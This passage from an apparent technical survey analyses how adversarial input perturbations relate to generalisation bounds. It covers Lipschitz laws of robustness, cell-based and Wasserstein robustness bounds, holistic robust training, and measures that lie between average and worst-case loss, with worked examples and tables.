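Here $\mathcal N(\eta,\cdot)$ is the size of a net with tolerance $\eta$, $D$ is the diameter of the region that contains the inputs, and $C_d$ depends only on $d$. The perturbation radius $\rho$ does not appear in this bound because the class $\mathcal F_L$ already contains the functions an attack produces, whereas in Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers, an attack adds a term that grows with $\rho$.

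### The bound over the whole class

For $d\ge3$ the net bound limits the complexity to order $(1+LD)/n^{1/d}$. Combining this with the forced gap gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and with a new constant $C_d$,

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2\ \le\ \frac{2C_d(1+LD)}{n^{1/d}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If $L\rho$ is negligible, the left-hand side is $\varepsilon$, and $L$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$, the rate Wu and colleagues proved for clean errors. More and colleagues conclude that including the attack does not change the order of the Lipschitz constant required to fit noisy data.

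Once $L$ passes the cut-off, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality holds automatically. The argument can therefore establish a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ only while $\rho$ is at most of order $n^{-1/d}$. For a fixed radius, it can never prove that $L$ exceeds $(\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon})/\rho$. Labels in $[-1,1]$ have $\sigma\le1$, so with $\rho=0.1$ it cannot prove a lower bound on $L$ above 10, whatever the noise level or amount of data.

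This restriction has a geometric reason. An attacker whose radius is larger than $n^{-1/d}$, roughly the distance between neighbours in an evenly filled region, can move a training input onto a neighbour with a different noisy label. No function can then have a small robust error on both examples, so the robust training error no longer falls well below the robust generalisation error.

For data sets of ordinary size, the constants matter more than the cut-off. With the constants in Wu and colleagues' theorem and data in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, the clean bound in the example does not reach $L=2$ until $n$ is about $10^{40}$. At any realistic $n$, the guaranteed $L$ is so small that the attack hardly affects the bound, but such a small $L$ is no real constraint.

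### Restricting the class to small robust losses

A bound over all of $\mathcal F_L$ includes functions with a very large loss, which training would never select. Local Rademacher complexity excludes them by restricting the supremum to functions whose loss has a mean square of at most $r$ on new data, while keeping the same average over random signs. Functions with a small loss usually fluctuate less from sample to sample, so this restriction gives much tighter bounds in many problems.

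More and colleagues bound the local complexity of the robust losses by a constant times

$$\frac{1+LD}{n^{1/d}}+\sqrt{\frac rn}.$$

From this they derive a second lower bound, for functions that fit $\varepsilon$ below the noise level and also satisfy $\mathbb E[\ell_\rho^2]\le r$, where $\ell_\rho$ is the robust loss on a new example. Let $\Delta$ be what remains of $\varepsilon$ after subtracting terms that vanish as $n$ grows, among them a multiple of $\sqrt{r/n}$. Provided that $\Delta$ is positive,

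$$L\ \ge\ \frac{2\Delta}{B+\sqrt{B^2+4\rho^2\Delta}},\qquad B=2\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+\frac{2C_dD}{n^{1/d}} .$$

They describe this as changing the order of the bound, which now depends on the perturbation radius and the localisation term $\sqrt{r/n}$.

Neither dependence seems to add a constraint on $L$. The calculations behind this judgement are not taken from the preprint, but they are short. Keep $\rho$ and $r$ fixed and let $n$ grow. Then $\Delta$ tends to $\varepsilon$, $B$ tends to $2\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}$, and the bound tends to

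$$\frac{\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}}{\rho},$$

which is the cut-off again. In the example it is 2. More and colleagues also give a simpler, slightly weaker form of the bound, which tends to $0.16/(0.06+0.04)=1.6$.

For the same functions, the clean argument gives a lower bound that grows like $n^{1/d}$ without limit. It even follows from the same corollary with $\rho=0$. An attack can only raise the loss, so a function whose robust loss has a mean square of at most $r$ has a clean loss with the same property, and it meets the corollary's conditions at radius zero. The bound then becomes

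$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta\,n^{1/d}}{2C_dD}.$$

Using the corollary at both radii at most doubles the probability of an unlucky training set.

The bound is strongest at $\rho=0$ for every $n$. The derivation requires $\rho^2L^2+BL\ge\Delta$, so a larger $\rho$ allows a smaller $L$. A stronger attacker is unlikely to make it possible to fit the noise with a function with a smaller $L$. This dependence on $\rho$ probably arises because $\rho$ enters the proof only through the upper bound on robust training error, which becomes less useful as $\rho$ grows.

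The localisation term changes little because noise keeps the robust loss from being small. The mean square is at least the square of the mean, so $\mathbb E[\ell_\rho^2]\ge\sigma^4$, and no function qualifies unless $r\ge\sigma^4$. Squared loss is at most 4, so values of $r$ above 16 exclude no functions. For $\sigma^2=0.25$ and 60,000 examples, $\sqrt{r/n}$ lies between about 0.001 and 0.016. With $d=10$, the other term, $n^{-1/d}$, is larger, at 0.33, and does not depend on $r$, so even a strict limit on the loss hardly lowers the complexity bound.

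### A steep function can have no robust gap

An example, also not from the preprint, shows that the forced gap really can disappear at large $L$, so its vanishing need not be an artefact of a loose inequality. Suppose again that inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, and that a random 5% of labels are $-1$ and the rest are $+1$. The constant function 0.9 reaches the noise level of 0.19. Add a narrow cone at each training input to bring the output to its label. The steepest cones must change the output by 1.9. For an attacker with $\rho=0.1$, the errors are as follows.

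| Function | $L$ | Clean training error | Robust training error | Robust generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| With cones of radius 0.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| With cones of radius 0.001 | 1,900 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

As with the earlier bump function, new inputs are too far from the training inputs for the attacker to move them onto a cone of either size, so all three functions have the lowest possible robust generalisation error. The function with wide cones has a robust gap of about 0.18, because the attacker cannot move a training input off its cone and the memorised labels remain nearly correct. The attacker can move training inputs off the narrow cones, so under attack the function with narrow cones behaves like the constant on both training and new inputs. Its clean gap is still 0.19, so the clean argument still applies to it.

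In the February abstract, More and colleagues say informally that a low robust generalisation error requires $L$ to lie in a range that they bound. Read literally, this claim conflicts with the table, where functions with $L=0$ and $L=1{,}900$ both have the optimal robust error. Their theorem supports the narrower claim that a function that fits below the noise level and has a small $L$ must have a robust generalisation gap, and that with enough data no such function exists.

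### Upper bounds and model size

The preprint does not justify Bubeck and Sellke's working assumption that a small robust generalisation error implies a small Lipschitz constant. Neither of its two main results gives an upper bound on robust generalisation error, since the argument uses only the fact that $R_\rho$ is at least $\sigma^2$.

The same lemmas could give an upper bound of $(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)}+L\rho)^2$ plus the complexity term. This would show that a smooth function with a small training error also does well on attacked new data, once $n$ is large enough. But for 60,000 examples in ten dimensions, with $L=C_d=1$ and $D=2$, the complexity term alone is $2\times3\times0.33\approx2$. This bound is useless because the constant function 0 never has an error above 1, and the real constants make the bound even larger.

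Neither result includes the number of parameters $p$, because $\mathcal F_L$ contains every function with a small enough slope, whatever the size of the network that computes it. The link is therefore to Wu and colleagues' law for arbitrary data, whereas the question came from experiments in which robust accuracy jumped at a certain network size.

Parameters could probably enter by the same route, although the preprint's bounds do not include them. In a class with $p$ parameters, $f_+$ and $f_-$ depend on the same parameters as $f$ and are no more sensitive to them. Bubeck and Sellke's complexity bound for isoperimetric data should then cover the robust losses too, up to constants. For large $n$, and ignoring logarithms, this would give

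$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2\ \lesssim\ L\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}} .$$

In the MNIST-sized example with $c=1$, one parameter per image and all other constants set to 1, $L$ has to be at least about 4.5 without an attacker. With $\rho=0.1$, the inequality guarantees only 1.5. So including $p$ would restore the role of model size, but the cut-off would remain and the clean law would still be the stronger statement.

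### Squared error and classification

The argument also relies on squared error to obtain the floor $\sigma^2$ and to convert $L\rho$ into a change in loss. Von Berg and colleagues' objection to using Lipschitz constants for classifiers therefore also applies here, although their paper is not a reply to the preprint.

The first step has a simple counterpart for classifiers when the loss counts mistakes, though it is not in either paper. Let $R^*$ again be the lowest clean test error in the class. An attacker can add training mistakes only at inputs within $\rho$ of the decision boundary. So if a classifier's clean training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$, its robust generalisation gap is at least $\varepsilon$ minus the proportion of training inputs that close to the boundary. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a proportion of 2%, the gap is at least 3 percentage points. This proportion takes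 the place of $L\rho$, and rescaling the scores does not change it. Turning this into a law would still require a bound on the complexity of the robust mistakes.

More and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch: they prove their theorems for squared error but train their MNIST networks with cross-entropy. They plan to extend the theory to Bregman divergences, the family of losses for which Das and colleagues proved the clean law, and to run experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet. They also train the MNIST networks without an attacker, so the experiments compare the clean laws and do not test the link to robust generalisation.

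They hope to tighten the bounds by using local Lipschitz constants both to estimate the attacked loss and to construct the net. This could help with functions such as the ramp in the one-dimensional example, which is steep only where no attack can reach. It would not help with the narrow cones, because their steep parts surround the training inputs.

There seems to be no published reply to the preprint yet. More and colleagues also suggest a connection with distributional robustness, in which an attacker can change the whole data distribution within some limit instead of moving each input separately.

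## Treating new data as a perturbation of the training data

More and colleagues suggest a connection with distributional robustness that rests on an older idea. A new example is rarely identical to a training example, but if it lies close to one, we can treat it as that training example after a small displacement. An attacker moves it a little further. If sampling error and attacks are both displacements, a bound on how fast the loss changes with distance limits their combined effect on the loss.

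### Similar losses within a cell

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this idea into a generalisation bound. Before seeing any data, divide the space of possible examples, inputs and labels together, into $K$ cells. Suppose that whenever a training example shares a cell with some other possible example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most $\omega$. Xu and Mannor call a learning algorithm with this property robust, although their definition involves no attacker. If losses lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

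$$|R_0(f)-\hat R_0(f)|\ \le\ \omega+b\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If every cell held exactly the right share of the training examples, we could match each new example with training examples from its own cell, and the two errors would differ by at most $\omega$. The actual shares are slightly off, but the square-root term bounds the total discrepancy, and each unit of it changes the average loss by at most $b$.

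For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$, cells of diameter $\gamma$ give $\omega=L_\ell\gamma$. Smaller cells reduce $\omega$ but increase $K$. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 0.05 for 100 cells and 0.48 for 10,000, and it passes 1 at about 43,000 cells. Even splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in half produces $2^{784}$ cells.

Xu and Mannor also give a version for classifiers. If a share $q$ of the training inputs lies within $\gamma$ of the decision boundary, the clean test error exceeds the clean training error by at most $q$ plus the square-root term. An attacker with radius $\gamma$ could change the decision on at most about the same share of training inputs. So a classifier whose decisions resist attack on the training set does nearly as well on clean new data as on the clean training data, provided that $K$ is much smaller than $n$.

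The theorem holds for any bounded loss, so it also applies to the robust loss, which is the supremum of the loss over the attacker's allowed perturbations. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the robust loss has the same limit on its rate of change as the clean loss, so the bound on the robust generalisation gap is no worse. The bump function shows why the number of cells, $K$, has to be small. Its loss changes slowly around every training example, but on a high-dimensional sphere, any cells small enough to keep the loss nearly constant around each example greatly outnumber the examples, and almost every new input falls into a cell with no training example.

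In their best-known result, Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. An algorithm is weakly robust if, for nearly all fresh samples of $n$ examples, its average loss on the sample exceeds the training error by an amount that vanishes as $n$ grows.

This equivalence is not very informative, because weak robustness nearly restates the generalisation it is meant to explain. By the law of large numbers, the average loss on a large fresh sample is close to the clean test error. The definition also no longer involves distance. In the one-dimensional example, a learner that always returns the jump function, with $L=\infty$, is weakly robust, and so is one that always returns the constant 0. Generalisation therefore requires neither a small Lipschitz constant nor a small robust error.

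### Occupied cells and local bounds

Xu and Mannor suspected that the dependence on $K$ could be reduced. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, did so by counting only the $T$ cells that contain at least one training example. In place of the square-root term, they have

$$b\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

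where $b$ is now the largest loss of the trained model itself. For 60,000 examples, 10,000 cells and $b=1$, the old term was 0.48. The new one is 0.42 if the data occupy 100 cells and 0.12 if they occupy 10. No such improvement is possible for every distribution, because a lower bound of order $\sqrt K$ holds in the worst case.

The gain depends on the data being concentrated. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if the cells' probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, $T$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. They expect real data to behave this way, since they tend to cluster or lie near a low-dimensional surface. The logarithm of $K$ can still matter, since it grows in proportion to the dimension. With the $2^{784}$ cells above, the new term is 0.91 even if only 10 are occupied.

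Neither bound improves $\omega$, which is a worst case over all the cells that contain training data. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that when the loss counts mistakes, a single cell makes $\omega=1$ if it contains both a correctly classified training example and a possible example that the model gets wrong. They prove that where classes overlap, every finite partition has such a cell, even for the best possible classifier.

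To fix this, they compute a value for each cell and average these values, weighting each cell by its share of the training set. They tested several versions, using 10,000 cells, on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 0.16 to 0.30.

| Value for each cell | How the bound combines cells | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in loss | Maximum | 1.34 to 1.53 |
| Largest difference in loss | Weighted average | 1.33 to 1.53 |
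| Average difference in loss | Weighted average | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Average loss | Weighted average | 0.44 to 0.63 |

Only the last two rows are informative, but they no longer include a worst case within the cell, so we can learn little about attacks from them. The last row is also nearly circular, because Than and colleagues estimate the average losses from 50,000 images that the networks did not train on. This amounts to measuring test error and adding an allowance for uncertainty. For the most accurate network, the weighted average before this allowance is 0.163, and the test error is 0.159.

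### Distributions near the training data

Instead of cells, one can use a distance between whole distributions. Let $\hat P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each training example probability $1/n$. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions near $\hat P_n$:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{distance}(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

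If the true distribution $P$ is one of the candidates $Q$, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the test loss. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, describe why $r$ is hard to choose. If $r$ is too small, the candidates may not include $P$, and if it is too large, the bound may be far above the test loss.

Many researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which, as mentioned earlier, is the smallest average distance that probability must move:

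$$\mathcal W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}(z,z')\big]$$

Each transport plan moves probability mass from $z=(x,y)$ to $z'$ so that $P$ becomes $Q$. A stricter version, $\mathcal W_\infty$, uses the largest distance that any mass moves instead of the average distance.

Robust error is a special case. If $Q$ must satisfy $\mathcal W_\infty(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho$ and labels cannot change, each training example can move by up to $\rho$, independently of the others. The worst $Q$ moves each one to the point of highest loss within that range, so the worst-case expected loss equals the robust training error $\hat R_\rho$. Replacing $\hat P_n$ with $P$ gives $R_\rho$. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, write adversarial training in an equivalent form.

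A $\mathcal W_1$ constraint limits only the average distance an attacker moves the inputs, so the attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable examples. In the one-dimensional example with the boundary at 0.5, the inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.5 from the boundary. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1 changes no decisions, but one who can move them by 0.1 on average can leave most inputs alone and push the nearest 39% across the boundary.

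### One inequality for all three quantities

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, describe an attack on new data as a transport plan. The attacker moves each new input by at most $\rho$ without changing its label, which turns $P$ into a distribution $P'$ with $\mathcal W_1(P,P')\le\rho$. The robust generalisation error of $f$ is its ordinary expected loss under $P'$.

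Sampling error adds a second displacement, from the training set to the true distribution. Write $\mathcal W_n=\mathcal W_1(\hat P_n,P)$ for its size. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathcal W_1(\hat P_n,P')\ \le\ \rho+\mathcal W_n .$$

If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$, moving probability by some average distance changes the expected loss by at most $L_\ell$ times that distance, a standard fact that *Concave Certificates* derives as a corollary. The expected loss under $\hat P_n$ is the clean training error, so

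$$R_\rho(f)\ \le\ \hat R_0(f)+L_\ell\,(\rho+\mathcal W_n).$$

For squared error with outputs and labels in $[-1,1]$, $L_\ell$ is at most $4\max(L,1)$ if we measure the distance between examples as $\|x-x'\|+|y-y'|$. The inequality therefore contains the clean training error, the Lipschitz constant and the robust generalisation error, but no measure of the model's size. It holds for every function at once, including one fitted to the sample, because $\mathcal W_n$ depends only on the two distributions.

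Like the earlier bound on robust error, the inequality gives only an upper bound. Its right-hand side is infinite for the jump function, and for the ramp the attack term alone is $40\times0.1=4$, the maximum possible squared error.

Read backwards, the inequality becomes a law of robustness. Suppose that $f$ fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level. Then $\hat R_0(f)\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ and $R_\rho(f)\ge\sigma^2$, so

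$$\max(L,1)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4(\rho+\mathcal W_n)}.$$

For data that fill a region of $d\ge3$ dimensions, $\mathcal W_n$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$, so at $\rho=0$ the bound on $L$ is of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$. Wu and colleagues obtained the same rate with their covering argument. The rates agree because both arguments bound the same quantity, since $\mathcal W_1$ also equals the largest difference between the averages of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 over the two distributions. With $\rho>0$, the lower bound cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(4\rho)$, a cut-off like the one in More and colleagues' argument, and the clean law is again the stronger statement.

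The label is an additional coordinate of each example, which raises the dimension to $d+1$ if labels can take any value in an interval but leaves it at $d$ if they are $\pm1$, because the examples then lie on two copies of the input space. *Concave Certificates* gives label changes an adjustable weight $\kappa$ in the distance $\mathrm{dist}(z,z')=\|x-x'\|+\kappa|y-y'|$. An infinite $\kappa$ suits an attacker who can alter only inputs, but it doesn't work for sampling error. If half of all labels in $P$ are $+1$ but the sample contains 30,100 of them out of 60,000, any transport plan from $\hat P_n$ to $P$ has to change some labels, which makes $\mathcal W_n$ infinite. The joint inequality therefore needs a finite $\kappa$.

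### Sampling moves the data farther than an attack

How large is $\mathcal W_n$? Suppose that the inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. The chance that a new input lies within $t$ of at least one training input is at most $nt^d$, since each training input accounts for at most a share $t^d$ of the ball's volume. Every transport plan has to carry probability at least as far as the distance between a new input and its nearest training input. Averaging that distance gives

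$$\mathcal W_n\ \ge\ \int_0^{n^{-1/d}}(1-nt^d)\,dt=\frac{d}{d+1}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

For 60,000 examples, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.48 in 15 dimensions and 0.99 in 784, so $\mathcal W_n$ is at least 0.45 and 0.98. When MNIST images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, the usual attack has length 0.1, which is several times smaller than the sampling displacement. With $L_\ell=4$, the sampling term in the joint inequality is at least 1.8 in 15 dimensions and 3.9 in 784, even though the constant function 0 never has an error above 1. Reducing $n^{-1/d}$ to 0.1 would take $10^{15}$ examples in 15 dimensions and $10^{784}$ in 784.

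This also makes it hard to choose $r$ in distributionally robust optimisation. With $r=0.1$, the candidate distributions include every attack on the training set, but not the true distribution. In a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, an $r$ large enough to include the true distribution would let the adversary move examples by an average of 0.98, and hardly any useful model could withstand that. Bennouna and colleagues criticise Wasserstein methods for ignoring sampling error, and argue that these methods overfit for the same reason as adversarial training.

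### Holistic robust training

Bennouna and colleagues begin with ordinary overfitting. When we fit one model to each of two independent training sets, the model fitted to the first set has an error on that set no higher than the other model's. On average, then, a fitted model does better on its own training set than on an independent one. They show that the generalisation gap of adversarial training is this ordinary gap plus a positive term they call the adversary shift. They take this as theoretical evidence for the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed.

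Holistic robust training, a method from Bennouna and colleagues, treats sampling error as a change in the training examples' weights rather than in their positions. An unlucky sample contains some kinds of example too often and others too rarely, so the adversary may reweight the training examples as well as move them. The reweighting can be at most $r$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. A set $\mathcal N$ limits how far each example can move. The adversary may also replace a share $\alpha$ of the examples, to allow for poisoning, where someone has corrupted part of the training data. In practice, the algorithm reweights the usual adversarial examples, and Bennouna and colleagues report that this adds almost no computing time.

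They guarantee that the holistic training loss is an upper bound on the attacked test loss with probability at least $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$. This guarantee holds for all models at once and does not depend on the dimension of the model class.

The guarantee does depend on the data, through the $O(1)$ term, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Let $\alpha=0$. A divergence of at most $r$ leaves at least $e^{-r}$ of the probability on the training examples and the points an attacker can move them to, which is 99% for $r=0.01$. Now suppose that the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and $\rho=0.1$. Almost no new input lies within $\rho$ of any of 60,000 training inputs. A classifier that is right near the training inputs and wrong everywhere else therefore has a holistic training loss of at most about 1%, but is wrong on almost all new data. The guarantee can hold here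 only if the $O(1)$ term is so large that $n$ has to grow exponentially with the dimension $d$.

The experiments are more encouraging than this worst case. Bennouna and colleagues compared training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with clean data, poisoned data, attacks at test time, and poisoning and attacks combined. They report that holistic training did better than adversarial training, TRADES, a standard defence against poisoning, and combinations of such defences. When they repeated Rice and colleagues' experiments with holistic training, robust overfitting largely disappeared. They also found that the holistic training loss was usually above the attacked test loss, unlike the training losses of earlier methods.

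They chose $\alpha$, $r$ and $\mathcal N$ using held-out data. Early stopping also relies on held-out data, so some of the benefit may come from this tuning. The results suggest that reweighting is a useful correction for real images, where new examples resemble the training set far more than random points on a sphere do.

### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* keeps the Wasserstein distance but replaces the single slope $L_\ell$ with a curve. Let $g(t)$ be the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause by moving any one training example a distance of at most $t$. An attacker with an average budget can divide it unevenly, as in the one-dimensional example, so $g$ can underestimate the increase in average loss. The bound therefore uses $C$, the smallest concave curve that lies on or above $g$. The worst-case loss over all distributions within $\mathcal W_1$ distance $r$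 of the training set is at most $\hat R_0(f)+C(r)$.

The jump function in one dimension shows the advantage. With fixed labels and training inputs up to the edges of the two intervals, the squared error stays at 0 until an example moves 0.2, then jumps to 4. The curve $C$ therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 4 at $t=0.2$ and is flat after that, so $C(0.1)=2$. The true worst case for an average budget of 0.1 is a mean loss of 1.55, with 39% of examples at a loss of 4. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant would be infinite. If each example has its own limit of 0.1, the corresponding certificate is the value of $g$ just above 0.1, which is 0 and equals the true worst case.

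For deep networks, the exact curve is usually too hard to compute, so the paper instead finds a concave curve for each layer and composes them. A ReLU layer's curve is a straight line, as in the ordinary product bound on $L$, but the curve for a layer with a saturating activation such as tanh flattens. For a small tanh network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations, the resulting certificate was well below the Lipschitz bound.

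This kind of certificate applies to distributions near the training set. To cover new data, the paper assumes that the true distribution lies within the budget $r$. The gap between clean test and training error is then at most the largest $C(r)$ in the model class. The dimension does not appear explicitly in this bound, but $r$ must be at least $\mathcal W_n$, which depends on the dimension.

The paper also claims to remove the dimension from the Rademacher complexity. Its theorem states that an attack changes the complexity of a loss class by at most $1/\sqrt n$ times the largest value of $g(\rho)$ in the class. A variant of Montasser and colleagues' hidden points is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. In this variant, the surroundings of the $n$ training images do not overlap, and each subset of the images has a classifier that is right on every image but wrong at a hidden point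 near each image in that subset only. All clean losses are 0, so the clean complexity is 0. The robust losses form every pattern of zeros and ones, which gives a complexity of 1/2. The theorem's limit on the change is at most $1/\sqrt n$ here, or about 0.03 for 1,000 images, so the theorem fails whenever $n$ is above 4.

For linear classifiers, the result agrees with the bound that Yin and colleagues proved. The paper's bound for deep networks relies on the general theorem, so it would need a separate proof. In the MNIST experiments, larger images did not lead to larger gaps, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

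### Assumptions that remove the dependence on dimension

The term $n^{-1/d}$ arises because the joint inequality covers every smooth function and every distribution on a $d$-dimensional region. Narrowing either one can help.

If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, $k$ replaces $d$. But even for MNIST, whose dimension is estimated at 10, $n^{-1/k}$ is more than three times the length of the attack. Kawaguchi and colleagues' condition, that most of the probability falls into a few cells, can be much more favourable, because a cluster in a high-dimensional space may need only one cell if the loss hardly varies across the cluster.

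Restricting the functions makes a larger difference. Tu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance only for the attack, and bound the sampling error by the size of a net for the chosen class of losses. Their bound becomes an ordinary generalisation bound when $\rho=0$. For example, the sampling error for linear functions with weights of bounded length is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of dimension.

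Isoperimetry and a limited number of parameters together have a similar effect. Let $G$ be an upper bound on the clean generalisation gap over the class. Combining it with the earlier inequality between clean and robust error on new data gives

$$R_\rho(f)\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)+G}+L\rho\Big)^2 .$$

For a class with $p$ parameters, Bubeck and Sellke's complexity bound makes $G$ of order $L\sqrt{cp/(nd)}$ when $n$ is large, ignoring logarithms.

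In the MNIST-sized example with one parameter per image and all constants set to 1, $G$ is about $0.036L$, compared with $\mathcal W_n\ge0.98$. If the clean training error is 0.01 and $\rho=0.1$, the bound on robust generalisation error is about 0.10 for $L=1$ and 0.63 for $L=4$. The bound passes 1 between $L=5$ and $L=6$. Assuming $L$ is near 1 is optimistic, since a function on a ball of radius 1 can go from $-1$ to $+1$ with $L=1$ only if the two classes lie at opposite ends of the ball.

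## Measures between average and worst-case loss

Robust generalisation error uses the largest loss within distance $\rho$ of each input, even if very few perturbations cause a loss that large. A random perturbation usually raises the loss far less. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that can be adjusted from the average loss over perturbations to the largest. These measures change only how much each perturbation of an input counts, whereas distributionally robust optimisation lets an adversary change the whole data distribution.

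### The power mean

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, start from a probability distribution $\mu$ over perturbations, for example the uniform distribution over all those of size at most $\rho$. Write $\ell(\delta)$ for the model's loss when the perturbation $\delta$ is added to an input. The power mean at that input is

$$M_q=\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

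At $q=1$, $M_q$ equals the average loss. Larger values of $q$ give high losses more weight, and as $q$ grows, $M_q$ approaches the largest loss if the loss is continuous and $\mu$ covers the whole ball. Averaging $M_q$ over the data gives an error that lies between average-case and robust error.

Suppose that 1% of the perturbations of an input cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. Then $M_q=0.01^{1/q}$, which is 0.01 at $q=1$, 0.1 at $q=2$ and 0.63 at $q=10$.

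Estimating $M_q$ is hard when $q$ is large, because random samples may miss the rare perturbations that dominate it. Rice, Bair and colleagues use the identity

$$\log M_q=\frac1q\int_0^q\mathbb E_t\big[\log\ell(\delta)\big]\,dt,$$

where $\mathbb E_t$ averages over perturbations drawn with probability proportional to $\ell(\delta)^t\mu(\delta)$. Their method raises $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$, so that the sampling drifts towards damaging perturbations, and takes the geometric mean of the losses it meets. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $q=1{,}000$, this gave 4.99, while the same number of steps of plain random sampling gave 1.22.

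With a per-pixel radius of 0.03, they found the following losses for three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest loss at $q=1$ and the lowest at $q=100$. Even $q=1{,}000$ is far from the worst case for the ordinary network. If its estimate is accurate and every image behaves like the average one, fewer than one perturbation in $10^{500}$ produces a loss as high as 18.

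Training can also minimise the power mean directly. On MNIST, the loss under attack was 1.65 after training with the new estimator at $q=1{,}000$, compared with 3.49 when the estimate came from random samples and 0.27 after adversarial training. This kind of training was difficult on CIFAR-10 because of the number of samples required.

### Ignoring a fraction of perturbations

It isn't obvious which $q$ an application needs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a parameter that is easier to interpret, the fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations that the measure may exclude. When the loss counts mistakes, an input fails if the model gets more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its perturbations wrong. For other losses, the measure is the smallest number $u$ such that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations have a loss above $u$.

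In the example with 1% bad perturbations, this measure is 0 at $\alpha=5\%$ and 1 at $\alpha=0.5\%$. It jumps at $\alpha=1\%$, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent. Robey and colleagues therefore train on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations. CVaR is never below the probabilistic measure, and a training program can estimate it from random perturbations.

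| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.01 |
| Power mean, $q=2$ | 0.1 |
| Power mean, $q=10$ | 0.63 |
| Probabilistic measure, $\alpha=5\%$ | 0 |
| Probabilistic measure, $\alpha=0.5\%$ | 1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=5\%$ | 0.2 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5\%$ | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 |

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) treats adversarial robustness as a yes-or-no question of whether the probability that a perturbed input keeps its class is below 1. This probability test differs slightly from adversarial robustness at $\alpha=0$, because an attacker can use a single bad point even though it has probability zero under a uniform distribution.

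### The cost in accuracy for Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues calculated how much the relaxation helps for two classes with Gaussian inputs. The class means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and perturbations are uniform over a Euclidean ball with radius smaller than the length of $\theta$. For linear classifiers and any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2, the lowest probabilistic error exceeds the lowest clean error by order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. At $\alpha=0$, the difference does not shrink as $d$ grows.

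The reason is that a random perturbation in high dimensions hardly moves an input towards any particular boundary. For $d=784$, its typical displacement in a given direction is about $\rho/28$, and only 1% of perturbations move the input more than $0.083\rho$ in that direction. An input therefore passes the test at $\alpha=1\%$ if it is $0.083\rho$ from the boundary, but it must be $\rho$ away to resist an attacker.

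When $\rho=1$, $\theta$ has length 2 and the classes are equally common, the lowest clean error is 2.3%, the lowest probabilistic error at $\alpha=1\%$ is 2.8%, and the lowest robust error is 15.9%. By the formulas in the paper, the same classifier achieves all three. So in this case, relaxing robust error to probabilistic error lowers the measured error but does not change the best classifier. The best classifiers differ when one class is more common than the other.

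### Learning with fewer examples

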